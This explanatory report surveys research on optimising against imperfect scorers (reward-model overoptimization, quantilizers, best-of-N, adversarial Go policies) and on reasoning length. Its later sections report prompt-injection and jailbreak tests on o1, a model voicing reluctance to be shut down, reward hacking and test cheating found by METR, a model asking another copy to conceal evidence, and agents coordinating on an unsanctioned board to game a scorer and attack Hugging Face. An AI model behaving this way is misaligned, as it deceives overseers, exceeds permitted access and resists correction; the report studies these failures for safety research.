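An objective can also fail without any random error, by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes, such as wealth or health, and assumes that people always prefer more of each. A limited resource restricts how much of everything is possible. The machine receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing its score on that objective as far as the resource allows.

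Their example is a content recommendation system. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The resource constraint is that the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, so overall value is 18.8. Optimisation helps at first, because attention adds more value to attributes that have received little of it. Overall value peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero, which leaves an overall value of 14.1. The measured objective rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

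In this case the loss is limited, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which happens when each attribute has diminishing benefits or rising costs. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to become very bad. The result holds for every incomplete objective and every optimisation method, if optimisation continues to its limit.

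This result is close to a formal version of value fragility, but it depends heavily on the resource assumption. If an essay can become clearer without becoming less accurate, optimizing only for clarity needn't reduce accuracy. The result also provides little information about how quickly such losses occur. Choosing the best of 16 drafts doesn't use up every resource that could improve the measured objective, but a system that controls a budget and works for months might come much closer to doing so.

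Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain, although this is difficult when nobody has listed them. The other is for people to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't block them.

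### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that maximize expected score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantilizer as a system that ranks the options in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

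With $q = 1\%$, no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to put in the objective, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000, however badly the scorer misjudges disasters. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is $\ln(1/q)$ by Beirami and colleagues' analysis, which is 4.6 nats here.

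Best-of-100 has the same limit of 100, so at that level a quantilizer is no safer. But unlike best-of-n, a quantilizer doesn't select harder when it gets more compute. With the rare flaw from the earlier example, a 1% quantilizer has an expected true value of about 1.7 even if it draws a million samples, compared with 0.01 for the best of a million. About a tenth of the quantilizer's choices are flawed answers, and the rest are good. If all errors are normally distributed, keeping the guarantee means accepting an expected true value of about 1.9 instead of the 3.4 from the best of a million.

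The guarantee is weaker if the base distribution includes harmful plans, and a quantilizer can't choose an excellent plan if the distribution contains none. *When to use quantilization* suggests that quantilization suits systems that learn from people, since a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a system picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of choices can become up to $100^{10}$ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that computing the best such policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

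### What the search can reach

The tail of the error determines whether the loss is mild or disastrous only if the system can reach answers in that tail. If one answer in a trillion exploits a serious flaw in the scorer, best-of-1,000 has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of returning such an answer. The search with ten blocks and 16 versions of each can amplify an answer's probability by a factor of at most 16^10, which is more than a trillion, so this limit would allow it to return an exploit every time. Whether it does depends on how the scorer rates unfinished answers. If each block leading towards the exploit also gets a high score, the search can build the exploit block by block, without sampling the whole answer by chance.

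A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers a strong search finds. Developers train and test reward models mostly on text generated by existing policies. Tree search and reinforcement learning can produce text unlike any of it, and the reward model's errors on that text may be larger and all in the same direction. Retraining the reward model on what the search finds can correct some of these errors, but the next search may find others.

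An exact verifier such as Lean doesn't have this problem, though the statement it checks may still omit something in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

None of these formulas gives the distance for a long chain of thought, because the same policy writes and judges every step. A chain that abandons nine plans and keeps the tenth may involve about as much selection as best-of-10, or almost none if the model would have chosen the tenth plan anyway. The formulas would apply if a model's learned values act like a scorer when it chooses between plans, but researchers dispute whether they do.

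## Experiments on searching against an imperfect scorer

In theory, strong selection can make answers worse, but only experiments can show how often this happens with real scorers. These experiments need two ratings of each answer. The system selects by one, and the researchers judge the result by the other, which the system never sees. Having people supply the second rating would be very expensive when a system samples thousands of answers per question.

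### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

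As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold score then follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

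They attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selection then favours ever longer answers, including some far longer than any people preferred. Ordinary random noise in the scores would only have slowed the improvement.

### Overshooting at runtime and in training

The two curves imply very different risks of over-optimizing. Under best-of-N, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. This divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so if quality peaks at 100 samples, the formula implies that losing the whole gain would take about 5 million.

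Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who trained for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps would therefore lose everything training gained. These calculations extend the curves a long way, but they suggest that it is much easier to overshoot badly in training than with best-of-N at runtime.

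At equal KL divergence, though, best-of-N improves and overoptimizes faster than reinforcement learning. Training changes a policy in many ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting its score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they compared the methods by the small model's score instead, the results looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The large KL bounds for tree search likewise don't measure how much harm it does.

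A KL penalty during training didn't help much either. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given KL distance, so it had an effect like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever its size. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this as a gap.

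A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and it exploited the reward model's errors to about the same extent. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they expect that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer.

They also estimated the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. With $k$ rounds of equal length, their formula adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold score. Using two rounds instead of one would raise the score at the old peak by 69%. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as reliable for the changed policy as the first was for the original.

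The curve for reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and found that it fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

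### Weak and strong scorers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured quality by whether answers were correct instead of using a gold model. They used five open policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four open reward models. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew sets of up to 8,192 from them. The table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of one policy, Mistral-7B, relative to a single answer. +100% means that accuracy doubled.

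| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 8,192 | GSM8K, cautious selection | MATH, best of 8,192 | MATH, cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM (about 8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With OASST, the weakest scorer, accuracy on GSM8K first rose with the number of samples but fell below single-answer accuracy by 8,192 samples. The other three scorers still improved on a single answer at 8,192 samples. On one question that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so with enough samples it would always select a correct one. A scorer can misjudge many average answers and still be safe for best-of-N if the answers it scores highest are correct. Size is only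 a rough guide to this, since the 3-billion-parameter scorer did better on MATH than the largest one.

The cautious method, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always return the answer with the highest score. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer and $r(y)$ its score, the method aims for the probability

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{b}\right)$$

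Here $b$ sets the degree of caution and $\lambda$ is a threshold chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores two points above the threshold gets only twice the boost of an answer that scores one point above it. Extra samples help the method estimate the threshold and find an acceptable answer, but they do not make it favor high scores more strongly.

This prevented the losses with OASST but gave up some of the gains with ArmoRM. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because the researchers reported its results at the best value of $b$ while keeping best-of-N at 8,192 samples. With a well-chosen number of samples, best-of-N performed about as well. The main advantage of the cautious method is that more compute won't ruin the result once $b$ is set.

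No selection method can fully make up for a poor scorer, however. Huang and colleagues prove that there are always cases in which the selected answers fall short of a good policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error on the original policy's answers. $C$ measures how rare good answers are, and equals about 100 if one answer in 100 is good. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. More samples can't reduce it, because they provide no new information about which scores are wrong.

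### Finding where to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) investigates where further selection starts to do harm, a point it calls the hacking threshold. In one experiment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the scorer perfectly accurate except on its highest-rated answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, the quality of the answers that best-of-N selected had clearly passed its peak by about 50 samples. By then, the highest-scoring answer comes from that top 5% in 92% of cases.

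Their remedy, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both the scorer's ratings and true ones. From these it calculates how many samples to draw. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks among the samples at random but favours high scores:

$$P(\text{answer } i)\propto e^{\lambda r_i}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the scores have no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the experiment with the faulty top 5%, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 samples onwards.

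Khalaf and colleagues then ran a more realistic test on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these scorers, results peaked early and then declined, and tuning kept them near the peak. Other scorers were so bad that any selection made results worse, so the best setting was to ignore the scorer.

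HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. For example, if the only good answers are those between the top 10% and the top 0.1% by score, along with the top 0.001%, then best-of-50 returns a good answer 95% of the time, best-of-10,000 only 10%, and best-of-a-million almost always. The theorem holds if quality changes direction only once from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. With more changes, calibrating with a few thousand answers can miss a later rise or fall.

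### Sampling instead of maximizing

Another remedy is to decide in advance how strongly the score should count and use extra compute only to carry out that decision more exactly. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, do this with a method called QAlign. It aims to give each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. To approach this distribution, it repeats three steps:

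1. Pick a random point in the current answer.
2. Keep the text before that point and have the model write a new ending.
3. Replace the old answer $y$ with the new one $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. A better-scoring answer of the same length always replaces the old one. An answer that scores $2\beta$ lower still does so 14% of the time, which prevents the process from simply climbing to the highest score. On questions with a definite answer, the method then takes a majority vote over the answers it has passed through.

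Faria and Smith tested QAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model trained for mathematics, and on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with a general one. Best-of-N lost accuracy at large budgets with both reward models, and sooner with the general one, while QAlign kept improving. With the general reward model, QAlign's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of a single answer. It also did better than a version of Tülu 3 trained directly on preferences, even when that version used the same runtime compute for a majority vote.

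Part of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N must come from the vote, since wrong answers that exploit the scorer may disagree with one another. The fairest comparison is therefore with weighted voting, which gives each independent sample a vote proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With unlimited samples, the two methods would give the same final answer. QAlign still did better in practice, probably because it starts from promising answers, while weighted voting relies on the model producing good ones by chance.

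Neither method corrects the scorer. If the scorer overrates an answer by $10\beta$, the target distribution raises that answer's probability by a factor of about 22,000 relative to an equally good answer scored without error. QAlign would then converge steadily on a bad distribution. Choosing $\beta$ large enough for the scorer's actual errors protects against this.

At small budgets, searching harder can still give better answers. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) built answers from blocks of text and spent most of the samples on the first few blocks. They compared this with best-of-30 at equal compute on eight models and four tasks, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each method's answers beat ordinary ones. The blockwise search did better in 31 of the 32 comparisons, even though some of its scorers had well under a billion parameters. The main comparison used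 only one budget, so it doesn't show at what budget the gains would end.

### Which scorer guides an image search

The scorer's influence is easy to see in image generation, because researchers can rate the same picture in several ways. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) used Infinity-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that builds a picture in 13 stages from coarse to fine. At each stage, a beam search completed several versions of the picture, scored them, and continued from the partial pictures behind the highest-scoring versions.

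They repeated the search with different scorers. CLIPScore estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, Aesthetic Score rates visual appeal without using the prompt, and ImageReward predicts which picture people would prefer. The table gives average scores on 200 prompts, with 390 pictures per search.

| Scorer guiding the search | Visual appeal | Match to prompt | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
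| None (a single picture) | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIPScore | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.92 | 0.79 | 1.50 |

Each measure rose the most when its own scorer alone guided the search. Searching for visual appeal made pictures match their prompts less well, and searching for a close match made them less attractive. Combining the three scorers improved every measure, but by less.

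The choice of scorer mattered more here than the strength of the search. When the researchers instead generated 390 separate pictures and kept the one with the highest Aesthetic Score, it scored only 7.19 for appeal but had the same prompt match of 0.67. Beam search therefore found more attractive pictures with no further loss in prompt match.

These ratings all come from models that could be wrong, so the results on a separate test of specific details are more informative. Choosing the best of 195 pictures by Aesthetic Score lowered the score for correct spatial relations from 0.26 to 0.23. ImageReward raised it only to 0.27, although it greatly improved colours and shapes. LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model that can interpret pictures and text, raised it to 0.36. Search could improve the arrangement of objects only when the scorer could recognise a correct arrangement. LLaVA-OneVision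 took 20 times as long per picture as ImageReward.

### More search for a flawed Go network

In the language and image experiments, the scorer is a separate model, and nearly all the policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results may not carry over to frontier models, or to a model that chooses between plans by its own learned judgement. The Go program KataGo is closer to a model that judges its own plans because, like AlphaZero, it relies on its own network's evaluations in its tree search. Users can set how many positions it examines per move.

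*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It still won about 96% of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Increasing the search more than 2,000-fold, to 10 million positions per move, lowered the adversary's win rate to 72%.

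KataGo's developer then added examples of the weakness to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the improved versions. One won about 90% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did much worse against larger searches. Another won 56% when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. They also trained their own version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at about 65,000 positions per move. That adversary had used roughly a quarter as much training compute as the defender.

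More search probably helps so slowly because the network scores the position at the end of every line. If it scores a whole class of positions wrongly, searching more lines repeats the error until one line runs far enough to reveal the loss. These positions don't require unusually deep calculation, since amateur players can easily learn to recognise them.

These win rates describe the worst case, because the adversaries were trained solely to beat KataGo and could query its network without limit. Ordinary opponents would seldom reach the positions they exploited. An optimizer that searches for high scores can exploit a reward model's errors in a similar way, without any intent to deceive it. But KataGo's error is about how to win, and the rules of Go fix what counts as winning, so the experiments provide little evidence about a system that has learned a wrong goal.

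### Exact checks of the wrong thing

If Huang and colleagues had selected answers with the answer key instead of a reward model, extra samples could not have lowered accuracy. Lean is almost as reliable for checking formal proofs as an answer key, but software tests often pass faulty programs.

An exact check can still miss part of what people want. The answer keys for GSM8K and MATH cover only the final answer, so a solution counts as correct even if it gets there through two mistakes that cancel out. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N might do less well relative to their cautious method if the test also required a valid proof.

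Gao and colleagues' gold model has this limitation too. They mention an earlier experiment in which people rated a robotic hand's attempts to grasp a ball, and the robot learned to only appear to grasp it. A gold model trained on such ratings would give this behavior a high score, so the gold score could keep rising even if the robot never grasped the ball.

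## Tests and incidents: what models pursue when they reason longer

In the reward-model experiments, an outside scorer chose among the answers, and its errors caused the failures. Within a single chain of thought, the model itself decides which facts matter, whose instructions to follow and which plan to abandon. The longer it reasons, the more of these decisions its learned dispositions can influence. Three sets of experiments published in 2025 and 2026 examined this effect in models from 2024 and 2025, with differing results.

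### Keeping to instructions under attack

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied how well two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attempts to mislead them. In the simplest test, the model receives an arithmetic problem, a marked block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker writes the block and tries to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. In another test, the model looks up a fact on a web page where the attacker has planted instructions. The researchers changed only how much the models reasoned and didn't train them against these attacks.

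Where the rules were clear, attacks usually succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The multiply-by-7 attack also failed at very low compute, apparently because the model couldn't yet carry out the attacker's instruction. It succeeded more often with a little more compute, then failed again with much more.

Extra reasoning helped little when the rules were vague. Attackers seeking forbidden information could rephrase a request until an answer no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policies, and this worked within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time to think may help a judge apply a clear law more reliably, but it doesn't remove loopholes in the law.

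Forty people also tried to make o1-preview violate its content policies, without knowing which of five effort levels the model was set to. They then tried each successful attack at the other four levels.

| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

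With 80 transferred attacks per level, the drop from 36% to 19% is probably real, but the differences among the top three levels could easily be due to chance. Attackers needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest setting as at the lowest, which is useful but far from complete protection.

A high effort setting is also different from an unusually long run. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in the longest runs.

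*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. But the effect reversed when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, presumably because a longer chain has more text that could reveal or repeat something harmful. The benefit also depends on earlier training. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra compute improves robustness more in models that are already robust, and differences in model size don't explain this.

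### Distractions and survival

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks around likely mistakes to find cases in which reasoning hurts performance. In one set of questions, someone has an apple and an orange, and the task is to count the fruits. The questions include up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, but the answer is always 2.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a larger or smaller budget. In the natural version, they let the model decide the length, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer.

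In both versions, Claude Opus 4 answered almost all the counting questions correctly with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it didn't drop like this when the researchers controlled the reasoning budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with a larger budget when the distractors were pieces of Python code.

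In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time correlated most strongly with grades (0.73). As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including a few example students with their actual grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

The logic puzzles are the tests most closely linked to search. In the natural version, the model worked through the clues systematically in its shortest answers, while in its longest it often tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed earlier deductions. In these longer runs, it generated many options but was poor at ruling them out. So a chain of thought can contain more search and still produce a worse answer.

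These failures show that a larger reasoning budget can strengthen a bad approach to a problem. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests, so the failures aren't evidence that long reasoning is usually harmful.

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. One set includes questions such as whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it because they have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1. Most of the other sets showed flat or noisy trends.

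Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop and often questioned whether this reluctance was real or simulated. Longer reasoning may have brought out a learned preference, or just produced a more elaborate reply to a question that invites introspection. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the model only answers a hypothetical question and never acts on its answer. Gema and colleagues also focused on this set because its trend was clear, so the result may partly reflect selection from 15 sets.

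*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) provides more direct evidence on how habits from training interact with runtime compute, by comparing models trained on flawed rewards with models trained on harmless data. In the first group, longer chains of thought increased the internal activity associated with reward hacking, and this activity often began early in the chain. The second group showed no such increase. This suggests that reasoning can amplify a habit of reward hacking without creating one, although internal activity is only an indirect sign of what a model will do.

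### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A model that fails may be pursuing the wrong goal or may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities by asking models the same question many times. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one another.

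| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 12 and 14, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 7 and 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The model that always answers 13 behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the answers of the model that alternates between 7 and 13 average to the correct value, though each one is wrong. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar formula based on the probabilities of each answer, and for software problems, they recorded which tests a program passed.

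The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that required longer reasoning. Because such questions are also harder, the researchers then divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

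This still doesn't show that reasoning longer makes a model less consistent. A model that can't find the answer may both write more and guess more. A long argument can also support more of the available choices than a short one, whichever model writes it. Changing the budget directly is a better test, and a larger budget slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Zaremba and colleagues' longest runs and R1's worst counting answers also fit the explanation that a long chain is often a sign the model is having difficulty with the problem.

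Sampling several answers has a larger effect. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups. Averaging $E$ answers cut variance to roughly $1/E$ of its original value and left bias unchanged. In the example above, averaging nine answers reduces the variance of the 7-and-13 model from 9 to 1 but doesn't improve the model that always answers 13. Systems that combine many attempts should therefore make fewer erratic mistakes, and a larger share of their remaining mistakes should be consistent. If a scorer chooses among the attempts, its biases can add more consistent mistakes.

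#### Criticism of the measure

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the term "incoherence" is misleading because it refers only to a ratio. A model could be extremely competent, with tiny errors, and still count as highly incoherent if most of its error was variance. The ratio can also rise when a model improves. If the model that answers 12 and 14 shifts to 10 and 12, its variance stays at 1 but bias² falls from 9 to 1, so variance's share of the error rises from 10% to 50%.

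RobertM also objects to the conclusions about larger models. In the Qwen3 experiments, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate an optimization program, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. He replies that the smaller networks lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. He raises no similar objection to the finding about length.

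One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper. He considers the link between task length and inconsistent errors extremely robust, and he thinks inconsistent failures would be safer because a model with an unintended goal would be less likely to pursue it across many copies or over a long time.

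That reassurance doesn't extend to goals that training rewards. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would dominate if a capable model had learned from a badly specified objective, though they believe their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind. Their revised post therefore recommends paying more attention to reward hacking. A model that reliably exploits a faulty test would have a strong bias in their sense, even if its method differed from run to run.

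### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR (2026) encountered that problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent software. In some attempts, the model cheated by obtaining hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

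| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of the three estimates is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model is not far beyond the state of the art.

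Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so METR must have detected cheating in every attempt at those. This fits the idea that more work at runtime leads to more cheating. But long tasks are also harder, and the model may have had no honest way to solve them. Long tasks also give the model more opportunities to cheat, as repeated sampling does. If it has a 0.1% chance of cheating at each step, it has a 10% chance of cheating at least once over 100 steps and a 63% chance over 1,000, even though its tendency to cheat is the same.

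Habits from reinforcement learning are another plausible cause. Training on checkable tasks rewards whatever passes the check, so a model that is sometimes rewarded for exploiting a faulty test can learn to look for others. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat. METR reported no comparison across effort levels, so its results don't show how much any of these causes contributed.

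Reports from everyday use have a similar limitation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and exaggerated claims of success, mainly by Anthropic's models. It acknowledges that the models were often working on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks in long runs, which probably makes such problems both more common and more visible.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared evidence of misbehaviour, because more serious problems would then probably come to light. A much lower rate of misbehaviour in a later model could worry METR more, since the model might have learned to hide its cheating. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

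### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI for six days in total and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

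About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unsanctioned message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

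A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. On this account, they had a narrow aim but pursued it at great length, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could all be useful steps. They wouldn't need a lasting goal of gaining power or harming the company to behave this way.

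Runtime search is a plausible part of the cause because the agents could build on one another's discoveries. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular cheat on its own. About six would find it, and there is a 99.8% chance that at least one would. If the agents share a board, all of them can use the cheat once one finds it. AlphaEvolve's database similarly lets later attempts build on earlier successes, but its developers designed that process, whereas nobody approved the one these agents used.

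The setup also contributed. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so whether an agent's behaviour was permitted depended mostly on its target, and the isolation between agents failed. Training may explain why so many of them focused on the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. A single incident can't settle these questions or show what the same agents would have done with less compute.

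The evidence about motives also has limits. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so a transcript isn't always a reliable record of an agent's reasoning. The agents also didn't all behave alike, as at least one recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

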